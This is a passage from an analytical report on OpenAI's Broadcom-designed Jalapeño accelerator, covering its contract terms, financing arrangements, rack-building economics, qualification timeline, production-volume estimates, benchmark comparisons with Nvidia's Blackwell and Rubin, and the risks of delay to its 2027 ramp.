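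The companies disclosed no price, minimum order or penalty for backing out, though some press coverage made the deal sound firmer. *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring* (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025) reported that OpenAI "agreed to buy" the chips and networking equipment. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was more cautious on the company's earnings call two months later, in December, calling the arrangement "an agreement and alignment of where we're headed", according to StatementDog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. He expected little from it in 2026 and said the 10 gigawatts would come in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

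The announcement also left out how OpenAI would pay. The two companies had not yet worked that out, according to The Information's *OpenAI's AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag* (May 2026).

### The 1.3 gigawatts for 2027

On 3 June 2026, Tan told investors that Broadcom had "a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 GW in 2027" for OpenAI, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. That is 13% of the 10 gigawatts and the only part that either company has publicly described as a contractual commitment with a date.

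Tan didn't say whether OpenAI had promised to buy the chips, Broadcom had promised to deliver them, or both. He mentioned no purchase order from OpenAI, though he said that Meta had placed an initial order for one gigawatt and that two unnamed customers had sent purchase orders worth $6 billion.

The price is not public either. The first phase would reportedly cost around $18 billion, and chip production for all 10 gigawatts could cost up to $180 billion, according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*, which relays The Information. Tech Jack Solutions, a much weaker source, put the first phase at 1.3 gigawatts weeks before Tan used the same number.

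If both figures are right, OpenAI's chips cost about $14 billion per gigawatt. That is plausible, though a little below the $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt that an analyst on the June call recalled Broadcom mentioning earlier. A pair of Jalapeño racks is estimated to use 161 kilowatts, so 1.3 gigawatts would run about 8,000 pairs. Broadcom's parts would then cost roughly $2.2 million per pair, or $17,000 per accelerator. At the market prices forecast for 2027, the memory would make up about a third to a half of that cost.

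Tan said in June that Broadcom had secured enough wafers and memory for its needs in 2026 and 2027 and was working on supply for 2028 and 2029. He was speaking about all of Broadcom's customers, so the remark doesn't guarantee any quantity for Jalapeño. Broadcom is also building a plant in Singapore to do some of its own advanced packaging, which Tan described in December as a way to make supply more secure.

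### Why Broadcom stopped offering racks

Broadcom's plan to sell complete racks began with a customer other than OpenAI. In September 2025, Tan announced more than $10 billion of orders for "AI racks based on our XPUs", according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. He didn't name the buyer. Some analysts guessed that it was OpenAI, and the guess appeared in the headline of IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips*. In December, Tan revealed that the buyer was Anthropic, a rival AI developer, and that the racks would contain Google's TPUs.

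Tan called the Anthropic order "a system sale", in which Broadcom would take responsibility for the whole rack and certify that it worked. The sale would have a lower profit margin. Kirsten Spears, Broadcom's finance chief at the time, explained that once the company started shipping more systems in the second half of 2026, it would pass through the cost of more parts it had not made, as it already did with the memory on its accelerators.

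Suppose Broadcom sells its own chips for $100 and they cost $32 to make, matching its semiconductor business's 68% gross margin that quarter. If it also resells $50 worth of other companies' parts at cost, revenue rises to $150. Its gross profit is still $68, but its margin drops to 45%, so investors who judge Broadcom by its margin would see a worse business.

By June 2026, Broadcom had dropped its earlier plan to supply complete systems and was selling only chips. When an analyst asking about falling margins wanted to know whether the question of racks versus chips was settled, Tan answered, "No rack. It's all chips," and Spears added that Broadcom was only in the chip business. Value The Markets' *Broadcom (NASDAQ: AVGO) Posts Record AI Revenue, Shares Fall* also reports this change.

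Neither executive gave a reason. Margins are the most likely reason, since Spears had warned about them in December and they came up again in a question. Cash may also have been a factor, since Broadcom's inventory had grown from $2.3 billion to $4.3 billion in two quarters, and selling racks would have meant paying for other companies' parts as well.

The change leaves Jalapeño's racks to Celestica, and Broadcom no longer plans to be responsible for the whole system. If a rack fails its tests, Celestica and OpenAI have to find out whether the fault is in a Broadcom chip, a cable or a cooling part. The companies have not disclosed how they divide the cost of such failures.

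Tan ruled out supplying racks on the same call in which he promised to "deploy" 1.3 gigawatts. Broadcom now seems to use "deploy" to mean delivering enough chips for that much capacity.

### Buying the chips or borrowing them

Celestica can buy the chips from Broadcom, install them and include their cost in the price of the rack. It then owns the chips until it sells the rack, and it may lose money if the customer cancels. Alternatively, the customer can buy the chips and send them to Celestica's factory, an arrangement called consignment. Celestica then charges only for its labor and the other parts.

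The choice greatly affects Celestica's accounts. Suppose the Broadcom chips in a pair of racks cost $2.2 million, and Celestica spends another $900,000 on labor and other parts and charges $1 million for them. The last row of the table assumes that Celestica builds one gigawatt of racks (about 6,200 pairs) evenly over a year, and that its customer pays 60 days after Celestica pays its own bills.

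| For each pair of racks | Consignment | Purchase, resold at cost | Purchase, resold with a 3% markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.00 million | $3.20 million | $3.27 million |
| Costs | $0.90 million | $3.10 million | $3.10 million |
| Gross profit | $0.10 million | $0.10 million | $0.17 million |
| Gross margin | 10% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| Cash tied up at one gigawatt a year | $0.9 billion | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion |

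Buying the chips more than triples revenue without necessarily adding any profit. It also ties up about $2.2 billion more. At 6% interest, that money would cost about $135 million a year, while a 3% markup on the chips would bring in about $410 million. A manufacturer with good credit might therefore prefer to buy, as long as it trusted its customer to pay. The $3.45 billion Celestica raised by selling shares in the third quarter would just cover the cash in this example, but Celestica has many other programs to fund.

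Neither OpenAI nor Celestica has disclosed which method they use. Consignment seems more likely, because the reported plans for financing Jalapeño involve a lender or Microsoft paying for the chips. That buyer could have Broadcom ship the chips to Celestica. But it could also buy finished racks, in which case Celestica might have to pay for the chips first.

Celestica's financial results may eventually indicate whether it is buying the Jalapeño chips itself. If it starts buying them in large numbers and reselling them at little or no markup, its revenue should jump and its gross margin should fall well below the recent 11.5%. Other large programs could have the same effect, so this would not be proof.

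### The Apollo and Blackstone platform

On the June call, Tan also announced that Broadcom was setting up a financing platform with Apollo and Blackstone, two large American investment firms, to fund more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028. Apollo was already launching the first part, worth $35 billion. Tan said the platform is for AI developers who "otherwise might have difficulty getting access" to Broadcom's technology, and he named Anthropic and OpenAI as customers it would serve.

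Broadcom has not published the terms. In a typical deal of this kind, investors fund a separate company, which buys the chips and leases them to the AI developer. The lease payments repay the investors over several years. Broadcom gets its money on delivery, and the developer doesn't have to pay the full price upfront.

The platform as a whole is meant to cover OpenAI's chips, but it is less clear whether the first $35 billion does. Telecompaper's *Broadcom attracts USD 35 billion funding* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the clients whose contracts this money would start, but no breakdown between them is public. At $14 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, $35 billion would pay for about 2 gigawatts of chips, a tenth of what the platform aims to fund.

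In August, Broadcom was talking to lenders about raising over $60 billion in debt for chips that would go to Anthropic and others, according to 金融界's *AI基建融资潮再添一例！博通((AVGO.US)为OpenAI芯片项目筹划逾500亿美元融资* (2026), a Chinese report based on foreign press accounts. Deutscher's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (2026) put the debt sought for an AI chip deal that month at up to $100 billion.

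On 8 October, 金融界 reported that Broadcom was arranging more than $50 billion for the accelerators it develops with OpenAI, with Apollo and Blackstone among the lenders in talks to take part. This was the first large financing reported specifically for OpenAI's chips, and it suggests that the June money covered little or none of Jalapeño's cost. At the same prices per gigawatt, $50 billion would buy 2.5 to 3.6 gigawatts of chips, roughly two to three times the amount promised for 2027. Some of the money may be for later chips or other equipment.

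Jalapeño chips would probably be worth far less to a lender than to OpenAI. If a company stops paying for Nvidia GPUs, the lender can take them back and rent or sell them to someone else. Jalapeño can run other developers' models, but nobody outside OpenAI has experience operating it, and there is no second-hand market. A loan for the chips therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's ability to pay or on a guarantee from a financially stronger company.

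### What Microsoft is supposed to do

Broadcom reportedly wanted Microsoft to be that stronger company. According to an OpenAI executive's memo to colleagues, Broadcom was willing in the spring of 2026 to finance the first phase only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of the chips. Microsoft would install the chips in its own data centers and rent them to OpenAI, according to the extracts from The Information in Newsquawk's *OpenAI's AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag*. A person involved in the talks said that Microsoft's commitment would make Broadcom confident of getting its money back.

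Based on the reported figures, Microsoft's share would be about $7 billion of chips and half a gigawatt of capacity. Microsoft had not agreed when the story appeared, and the memo warned that it could decline, which would change the terms of the financing.

OpenAI was not enthusiastic either. Sachin Katti, an OpenAI manager, called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" in an internal message, according to The Decoder. Microsoft would presumably want to profit from the rent, which would reduce the savings OpenAI hopes to make with its own chip. Katti wrote that OpenAI was going ahead for strategic reasons and that the arrangement would apply only to the first chip.

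Within weeks, Tan was describing the 1.3 gigawatts as a contractual commitment, so the companies had either settled the dispute or signed a contract with conditions attached. Tan's mention of Microsoft in OpenAI's launch announcement implies that Microsoft will house some of the chips, but not that it will buy them. Microsoft has not publicly confirmed a purchase.

OpenAI emphasizes its own control more. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, called Jalapeño "a credible first-party path" alongside other companies' accelerators. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, also named Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon's cloud business and several others as suppliers of OpenAI's computing capacity. "First-party" describes who designed the chip and decides how to use it. OpenAI could have that control even if other companies owned and housed the chips.

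The reports leave three possible owners, and different batches of racks could have different ones.

| Owner of the chips | Where the racks would stand | What OpenAI would pay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own or a partner's data center | The full price, from its own funds or loans | Implied by press reports that it "agreed to buy" |
| Microsoft | Microsoft's data centers | Rent to Microsoft | Reported as a proposal for about 40% of the first phase |
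| A company funded by lenders | OpenAI's or a partner's data center | Probably lease payments | Broadcom's platform, and reported talks in October |

The October 2025 agreement allows for all of these, since it provides for racks in both OpenAI's facilities and partners' data centers. Microsoft is the only company that either OpenAI or Broadcom has named as a future host of Jalapeño. Friar's list covers OpenAI's computing suppliers in general, so some companies on it may not receive the chip.

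### Can OpenAI afford it?

Doubts about OpenAI's finances predate Jalapeño. In September 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend over $17 billion more than it took in during 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $45 billion in 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc. Paying $18 billion at once for the first phase would have equaled about half the shortfall expected for 2027, though those forecasts are now more than a year old.

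OpenAI is also private, which makes it harder to borrow against its shares. According to The Decoder, SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, reportedly had to cut a planned loan backed by such shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders couldn't reliably value them. Broadcom's request for a commitment from Microsoft is more telling, because Broadcom knows the project well and wants the sale.

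Friar argues that better technology will pay for itself because more efficient chips lower the cost of each answer, lower costs make more uses worthwhile, and the resulting growth funds the next investment. She also argues that having several suppliers helps OpenAI keep prices down. Tan, on the seller's side, told investors in June that demand from companies and consumers was driving an "insatiable" need for computing, and that customers were ordering early because chips, memory and power all take so long to arrange.

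Both arguments concern what happens once the chips are running, but OpenAI, or whoever buys for it, has to commit money long before then. Lenders would provide that money. If a lender advanced $18 billion at 8% interest and OpenAI repaid it in equal installments over five years, OpenAI would pay about $4.5 billion a year, or $22.5 billion in total. Installments are much easier to manage than a single payment, but the interest would add a quarter to the price. OpenAI would also have to keep paying if a later chip made Jalapeño obsolete, and Friar says that future generations are already underway.

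## From test samples to volume production

OpenAI can start earning back the cost of Jalapeño only once the racks are processing users' requests. In late August 2026, it still had only engineering samples. A new chip must pass several stages of testing before a company can safely build it by the hundred thousand, and a serious problem at any stage can send the design back to TSMC.

### What happens after the first chips return

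Bring-up is the work of getting a new chip to run. Engineers raise the supply voltage slowly while watching for short circuits, start the clock at a low speed and check that they can read and write the chip's registers. They then tune the memory and network connections and run real programs. When something fails, the cause may be the chip, the board, the test equipment or the software, and finding it often takes longer than fixing it.

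Jalapeño passed this stage quickly. The first chips probably reached the laboratory around the end of May. By 24 June, OpenAI had reported that they were running at the clock speed and power planned for production, which the first chips of a new design often fail to reach. Programmers could also check their code before running it on a chip by using OpenAI's simulator, chilisim, which predicts the hardware's performance to within 5%, according to SemiAnalysis. In less than two weeks, the team more than doubled throughput at some settings. Within eight days, it went from running a model across eight chips to using 32.

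Engineers first try to work around any faults they find, for example with software that avoids a bad circuit. If that fails, they revise the chip. A revision that changes only the wiring can use wafers that the factory set aside before adding the metal layers, which saves weeks. Jalapeño's revised version, B0, probably also changes the transistors, which would rule out using those wafers. SemiAnalysis says B0 improves efficiency and tracing (recording what the chip does from moment to moment), and reports no fault that made the original version, A0, unusable. Broadcom's Hock Tan says Google's TPUs go from definition to production without a repeat tape-out, whereas Jalapeño has had one, though it may not have needed it.

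Production qualification tests whether the chip will keep working for years. A widely used industry standard calls for running 231 chips from three production batches at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, with no failures. If 1% of chips had a flaw that this test would expose, the chance of all 231 passing would be 0.99²³¹, or about 10%, so a clean result makes a flaw that common unlikely. A company may test fewer chips when the package is this expensive, which gives weaker evidence. OpenAI has not disclosed its own tests.

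The racks need qualification too, because even rare chip failures become frequent across many chips. Suppose each chip fails once in five years on average. A rack of 128 chips would then have a failure about every two weeks, and a system of 2,048 chips would have one about every 21 hours. If the true rate were three times as high, the 2,048-chip system would lose a chip about every seven hours, and OpenAI would need more spare parts and technicians. OpenAI can measure the rate only by running many chips for a long time. At the five-year average, a single rack would have about six failures in three months, too few for a precise estimate.

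The first production units therefore also serve as a test. They go to a few sites, where the operator learns how often they fail and how long repairs take. The suppliers then raise their output month by month.

### Where Jalapeño stood in early December 2026

| Stage | State on 6 December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | Done in November 2025 | SemiAnalysis |
| Bring-up | Samples running at target speed by 24 June 2026 | OpenAI |
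| First shipments from Broadcom | Made in the quarter that ended on 2 August | Hock Tan |
| Revised chip, B0 | In the fab on 25 August, with no later report | SemiAnalysis |
| Production qualification | Under way on 25 August, with no announced end | OpenAI |
| First deployment | Planned by the end of 2026, apparently not yet announced | OpenAI |
| Volume production | Planned for 2027 | OpenAI and SemiAnalysis |

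Broadcom's shipments do not mean that Jalapeño had entered production. On the 2 September earnings call, Tan spoke of "production shipments" of Google's newest TPU and Meta's next accelerator. He said only that Broadcom had "shipped" OpenAI's Jalapeño and that shipments would continue, according to StatementDog's transcript. The chips Broadcom shipped before August must also have been the original A0 version, since B0 was still in the fab weeks later.

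B0's schedule leaves little time for packaging and testing before the end of the year. After three to four months in the fab, the B0 wafers would have come out between September and December. Packaging takes weeks, and a 1,000-hour test would add another six. Unless B0 came out early in that period, any racks OpenAI installs in December will probably contain A0 chips, or B0 chips that have not finished qualification. Either would be acceptable for a small deployment, but OpenAI would have less reason to build hundreds of thousands of A0 chips when a version with about 25% better performance per watt is months away.

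SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI is working with neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) and will gather reliability data with its data center partners through January 2027. So qualification, in the broad sense, will continue after the first racks are running.

Broadcom, which delivers the chips, will publish its next results on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026). Until then, its September call is its latest statement.

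### What the companies promised

| Date of statement | Source | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The Information, relayed by Tom's Hardware | Launch slips from the second quarter of 2026 to the third at the earliest |
| October 2025 | OpenAI and Broadcom | Racks from the second half of 2026, 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Initial deployment by the end of 2026 |
| June 2026 | Broadcom, in Axios | First commercial use by the end of 2026 |
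| June 2026 | OpenAI, in Axios | The real volume in 2027 |
| August 2026 | SemiAnalysis | Gradual ramp in 2027, with most output at the end of the year |
| September 2026 | Hock Tan | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, over 5 gigawatts in 2028 |

The official schedule has barely changed since October 2025. The only reported delay came before then, and Tom's Hardware describes the second-quarter date as an internal goal. Whether OpenAI met the revised date depends on what "launch" meant, because Broadcom was shipping chips by the beginning of August, but none had yet been used to answer a customer's request.

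OpenAI told Axios the week of the launch announcement that the real volume would come in 2027, and in August it said to expect only a limited number of systems in 2026. Tan's wording in the announcement suggested a larger start. He spoke of deploying "gigawatt scale data centers with Microsoft and other partners beginning in 2026". That is consistent with a small number of systems, because a site that will eventually use a gigawatt can begin with a single rack.

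Nobody has published that number. As an illustration, ten pairs of racks would hold 1,280 chips and draw about 1.6 megawatts, roughly a thousandth of the amount planned for 2027. OpenAI's next goal after the first deployment is 100 megawatts, which would take about 80,000 chips.

### What 1.3 gigawatts means in chips

The companies measure their plans in gigawatts, whereas the suppliers have to make a certain number of dies, memory stacks and racks. To convert one into the other, divide the total power by the power per chip:

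N = P / p

P is 1.3 billion watts, and p is the planned power per chip. If p covers only the 700-watt package, N is about 1.86 million. This is an upper bound because it leaves no electricity for host processors, switches or cooling.

A realistic p is nearly twice as large, because whole racks use about 1.25 kilowatts per chip by SemiAnalysis's figures. It would be nearer 1.2 kilowatts if the chips ran slightly below their rating, and about 1.5 if the 1.3 gigawatts also had to supply the building's cooling. Tan has not explained which equipment the 1.3 gigawatts includes. A p between 1.2 and 1.5 kilowatts gives between 0.87 million and 1.08 million chips.

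The table carries these numbers back through the supply chain. It assumes that:

- a wafer gives 43 usable compute dies, the earlier estimate for a mature process with one core defect tolerated
- 90% of packages pass their final test, and the rest are a total loss, including their memory
- every package has six memory stacks
- OpenAI buys no spare chips
- output is the same in all 12 months

| | 700 W per chip (upper bound) | 1.2 kW per chip | 1.5 kW per chip |
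|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips | 1.86 million | 1.08 million | 0.87 million |
| Systems of 2,048 chips | 907 | 529 | 423 |
| HBM4 stacks | 12.4 million | 7.2 million | 5.8 million |
| Wafers of compute dies | 48,000 | 28,000 | 22,400 |
| Working chips per month | 155,000 | 90,000 | 72,000 |
| Wafers per month | 4,000 | 2,300 | 1,900 |

In the two realistic cases, Jalapeño would need a little over 1% of TSMC's reported 3 nm capacity, plus some wafers for the smaller input/output dies.

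The wafer estimate depends heavily on yield. At 43 usable dies per wafer, one million working chips would require about 26,000 wafers. If OpenAI could use only perfect dies, about 25 per wafer, it would need 44,000.

Memory is a larger commitment. The stacks in the realistic cases total 1.7 to 2.1 billion gigabits. Even if Samsung delivered all 800 million gigabits that the Korean press reported for late 2026, and OpenAI saved them all for 2027, they would cover less than half of that year's needs.

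### How steep the ramp would be

The monthly averages understate the peak output required, because production will start slowly. If the suppliers deliver one million chips in 2027, a hypothetical split would be 5% in the first quarter, 10% in the second, 25% in the third and 60% in the fourth. This fits SemiAnalysis's description of a ramp with most output at the end of the year.

| Quarter of 2027 | Chips per month | Compute wafers per month | Pairs of racks per day |
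|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17,000 | 430 | 4 |
| Second | 33,000 | 860 | 9 |
| Third | 83,000 | 2,200 | 21 |
| Fourth | 200,000 | 5,200 | 51 |

At the peak, Jalapeño would use about 3% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers. If about 24 interposers fit on each interposer wafer, the packager would need over 9,000 of those wafers a month. If each rack test took three days, Celestica would be testing about 150 pairs of racks at any time, which together would draw about 25 megawatts.

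Wafers for racks that start running in the fourth quarter must enter the fab between roughly April and June. By then OpenAI will have a few months of experience with small deployments and the reliability data it is collecting through January. If it waited for a full year of data before ordering in volume, most of the chips would arrive in 2028.

Broadcom's 2027 fiscal year ends around 31 October 2027. According to StatementDog's transcript, Tan told analysts that he was referring to fiscal years when he discussed how much of his customers' planned capacity would be ready in time. If that also applies to OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts, Broadcom has to deliver the chips before November, which is hard to reconcile with a schedule that puts most of the output at the end of the calendar year. Either production will rise earlier than SemiAnalysis expects, or part of the 1.3 gigawatts will fall into Broadcom's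 next fiscal year.

Delivering the chips is also easier than getting them into service. A package that Broadcom ships in December 2027 might not handle user queries until the spring of 2028. OpenAI could therefore have far less than 1.3 gigawatts of working Jalapeño systems at the end of 2027, even if Broadcom kept its promise.

### How the samples compared with Blackwell

A few months matter because Jalapeño's advantage shrinks as Nvidia releases newer chips. The published advantage is over Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300.

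OpenAI tested its samples on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, which measures the whole process of answering a request. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and a reply of about 1,000. An operator can process many users' requests together, which produces more text per watt but makes each user wait longer. OpenAI therefore compared the systems over a range of settings, from the most energy-efficient to the fastest for each user.

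| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kW, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Time for a whole request | Top speed for one user, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 (1.9 times) | 1.03 and 1.80 s | 1,459 and 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 (1.7 times) | 1.65 and 5.99 s | 700 and 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 (1.5 times) | 1.56 and 5.31 s | 694 and 182 |

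OpenAI also published much larger ratios, up to 104 times Nvidia's throughput on DeepSeek R1. These compare the two systems at the highest speed per user that Nvidia's could reach. At that speed, a GPU system serves very few users at once, so its total throughput is tiny and almost any system that can go faster will show a very large ratio. The ratios of 1.5 to 1.9 are a better guide to what OpenAI would save on ordinary traffic.

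Even those figures may overstate Jalapeño's lead, because OpenAI divided each result by the rated power of the accelerator package alone. Jalapeño's racks draw about 80% more power than their chips' combined rating, while a GB300 rack draws roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts, about 35% more than the combined rating of its 72 GPUs. Using whole-rack power would reduce Jalapeño's lead on the two larger models from 1.5–1.7 times to about 1.2–1.3 times. On the other hand, the Jalapeño samples never drew more than 550 watts, and OpenAI did not publish what Nvidia's chips actually drew.

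SemiAnalysis counted all the power in its own charts and still ranked Jalapeño above every other chip it compared. It watched InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models scored as well on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, as they do on Nvidia's chips. The accuracy check matters because a chip can gain speed by calculating less precisely.

But SemiAnalysis did not run the full benchmark itself, and OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The workload was also easy because each test request stood alone, whereas an AI agent works through many steps and keeps returning to a growing body of text. SemiAnalysis has a harder benchmark for agents, AgentX, but had seen no Jalapeño results on it. Nvidia and AMD have published AgentX results on newer and larger models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. OpenAI says Jalapeño's lead grew on OpenAI's own frontier models, but it has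 not published those results.

### The comparison with Vera Rubin

SemiAnalysis thinks Jalapeño should be compared with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, rather than with Blackwell, which a new custom chip with newer memory ought to beat. Vera Rubin and Jalapeño both use HBM4, and Nvidia was beginning to ship Vera Rubin to customers in August 2026, when OpenAI had only samples of Jalapeño.

Jalapeño also produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in its best public results, which Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave released in July. The cost per token was almost the same. Unlike the Jalapeño results, the Rubin results used speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. SemiAnalysis estimates that this technique cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five, so Jalapeño could move well ahead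 once OpenAI adds it, but nobody has yet measured the gain on this chip.

SemiAnalysis also reports that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200, but this figure isn't directly comparable to Jalapeño's 1.5 to 1.9 because the baselines differ. Rubin's software was still immature in July, so SemiAnalysis compared Rubin with GB200 results from 2025, when Nvidia's software for that system was equally immature.

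Tan's efficiency claim was more modest than SemiAnalysis's. He told investors in September that Jalapeño is "comparable to Vera Rubin GPUs in running OpenAI workloads", according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. He gave no figures. SemiAnalysis's results don't support his claim of half Rubin's cost, at least until speculative decoding works on Jalapeño.

The early results therefore put Jalapeño slightly ahead of Rubin or about even with it. Neither chip had mature software, so both should improve. By the time Jalapeño arrives in volume in late 2027, Rubin will have been on sale for more than a year, and Nvidia will probably be preparing or selling Rubin's successor. A six-month delay would hurt Jalapeño more than a small shortfall in speed.

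### The second and third generations

On 25 August, OpenAI described the second generation of Jalapeño as "deep in development" and the third as taking shape. A week later, Tan said that the second was approaching tape-out and that Broadcom was also developing the third with OpenAI.

If the second chip tapes out around the end of 2026 and moves at Jalapeño's pace, the first samples would arrive in mid-2027, the first racks would begin operating around the start of 2028, and volume production would follow late that year. An experienced team with working software might shorten this schedule, but a fault in the first silicon would lengthen it.

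Tan expects OpenAI to deploy over 5 gigawatts in 2028, split between Jalapeño and its successor. That is about four times the 2027 figure, or about 4 million chips if the successor uses as much power per chip as Jalapeño. If the successor follows Jalapeño's timetable, it will contribute little in the first half of 2028, and Jalapeño will have to supply most of the early growth. A faster successor would give OpenAI a reason to cut Jalapeño's run short. Deploying 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 and over 5 in 2028 would leave up to 3.7 of the agreed 10 gigawatts for 2029.

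OpenAI told Axios in June that it was considering using its own chips for training as well as inference, so later chips may do both.

### What is likeliest to delay the ramp

The biggest risk in the first half of 2027 is B0, the revised silicon. A0 took about six months to get from tape-out to the laboratory. If B0 had a serious fault, another revision could take about as long, and much of the volume planned for late 2027 would move into 2028. This is unlikely because A0 worked well from the start, but a single mistake at this stage could cause a longer delay than at any other. The network is also less proven than the chip. The largest test SemiAnalysis describes spread a model over 32 chips, a quarter of a rack.

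The supply of wafers and memory looks safer for the planned quantity. Tan told investors in September that Broadcom had secured enough supply to double its AI revenue to about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year, and double it again to $230 billion in 2028. Demand exceeded that supply, so OpenAI would have trouble getting more than the planned quantity.

Tan named substrates as a key bottleneck. Broadcom's new plant in Singapore will start producing them during the company's 2027 financial year. When an analyst asked whether any accelerator would use the plant, Tan didn't name one, so the plant's effect on Jalapeño is unclear.

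Rack assembly shows no sign of falling behind. Celestica's third-quarter revenue beat the top of its forecast, and the company raised its full-year outlook, according to Evertiq. But its factories have not yet built Jalapeño racks in quantity, and making fifty pairs a day would severely test a new design.

Later in 2027, buildings and electricity are the most likely cause of delay. Tan said Broadcom could ship significantly more chips but wondered whether customers would deploy them "on a timely basis", according to CRN. He lowered his revenue forecast for that reason, which makes his concern more credible. The plans he described for Broadcom's largest customers add up to about 30 gigawatts over two financial years, and he expects somewhat less to enter service. At the roughly $14 billion per gigawatt reported for OpenAI's chips, his two-year revenue forecast would cover about 25 gigawatts.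 The comparison is rough because prices differ between customers and the revenue includes network chips.

SemiAnalysis agrees that electricity limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does. A company can order more accelerators faster than a utility can build power lines, so some operators install gas turbines on site while they wait for a grid connection. SemiAnalysis considers the software already proven and expects the main obstacles to reaching 100 megawatts to be how many chips the suppliers can make and how well OpenAI and its partners can deploy and run the data centers.

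OpenAI also doesn't control all the data centers it uses. On the September call, an analyst pointed out that AI developers depend on cloud companies for space and power, and that those companies may prefer other chips. Tan agreed that this was true in the short term, but he expects OpenAI to run its own data centers eventually. An electricity shortage could favor Jalapeño, because OpenAI would want its most efficient chip wherever power is scarce. But a site designed for Nvidia's racks may need different cooling, cabling and floor plans before it can hold Jalapeño racks.

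Financing could delay the orders. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said in September that the first $35 billion from its platform with Apollo and Blackstone was for a one-gigawatt Anthropic deployment. The money for OpenAI's chips must therefore come from elsewhere, and lenders were reportedly still in talks in October. If the wafers for the late-2027 peak have to start entering the fab in April, those talks can't run far into the new year unless Broadcom orders the wafers at its own risk.

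Tan estimates that a gigawatt of computing can bring an AI developer $30 billion of revenue a year. At that rate, each month's delay to the full 1.3 gigawatts would cost OpenAI more than $3 billion in revenue, unless it could fill the space with other chips. If the chips were finished before the buildings, OpenAI or its lenders would also be paying for hardware in storage. Interest at 8% on $18 billion is $120 million a month.

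## How Jalapeño's supply chain compares with those of other AI chips

Google began using its own accelerator, the TPU, in 2015. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta followed with chips called Trainium, Maia and MTIA. All four still use Nvidia's GPUs.

| Chip | Designer | Implementation partner | Foundry | System builder | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | OpenAI | Broadcom | TSMC, reportedly | Celestica | Microsoft and other partners |
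| TPU | Google | Broadcom, with MediaTek rumored | TSMC | Celestica and Taiwanese suppliers, reportedly | Google and cloud partners |
| Trainium | Amazon | Marvell and Alchip, reportedly | TSMC | Not confirmed | Amazon |
| Maia | Microsoft | Marvell, reportedly | TSMC | Not confirmed | Microsoft |
| MTIA | Meta | Broadcom | TSMC, reportedly | Not confirmed | Meta |
| Nvidia's rack systems | Nvidia | None | TSMC | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | Cloud companies and AI developers |

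Broadcom's role is well documented because its chief executive, Hock Tan, discusses Google, Meta and OpenAI on earnings calls. Who builds the racks is less well documented. A newsletter reposted on SemiWiki calls Celestica Google's primary builder of liquid-cooled racks. DIGITIMES's *News tagged Celestica* lists an April 2026 report that Taiwanese suppliers were gaining share as Google increased production of new TPU servers. Sacra's *Google expands TPU distribution via Fluidstack* reports that some TPUs are also in data centers Google doesn't own, through the cloud company Fluidstack.

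Amazon's and Microsoft's design partners are the least certain entries. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom’s AI chip business jumps 106%* (2026) lists both among the companies that Broadcom helps to design processors. Most other press reports instead name Marvell, an American competitor of Broadcom, for both companies, and also Alchip of Taiwan for Amazon.

### How much each company does itself

Nvidia does most of the engineering in-house. Its staff design the chips, lay them out, develop the network switches and specify the rack in enough detail for several manufacturers to build it. Nvidia also orders its own wafers. It can afford this work because it sells the products to the whole industry.

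Amazon probably handles more of its chip supply chain itself than other owners of custom chips do. It bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015, and TSMC has reportedly decided to give Annapurna more 3 nm capacity, which suggests that Amazon negotiates for wafers itself. OpenAI leaves the layout, and probably the wafer orders, to Broadcom.

OpenAI differs most from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta after the chip is finished. Those companies have their own data centers and can pay for hardware with profits from other businesses, while OpenAI relies heavily on other companies' buildings and on outside money. Before it can use a batch of Jalapeño racks, it has to arrange space, electricity and financing with several companies, and a delay at any one of them can hold up the rest.

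### Who loses money if the chips aren't needed

Someone has to order wafers months before anyone knows exactly how many chips a data center will take. Nvidia carries much of the risk of ordering too many, and in October 2025 it had about $50 billion in commitments to suppliers. If a customer cancels, Nvidia can usually sell the same GPUs to another customer.

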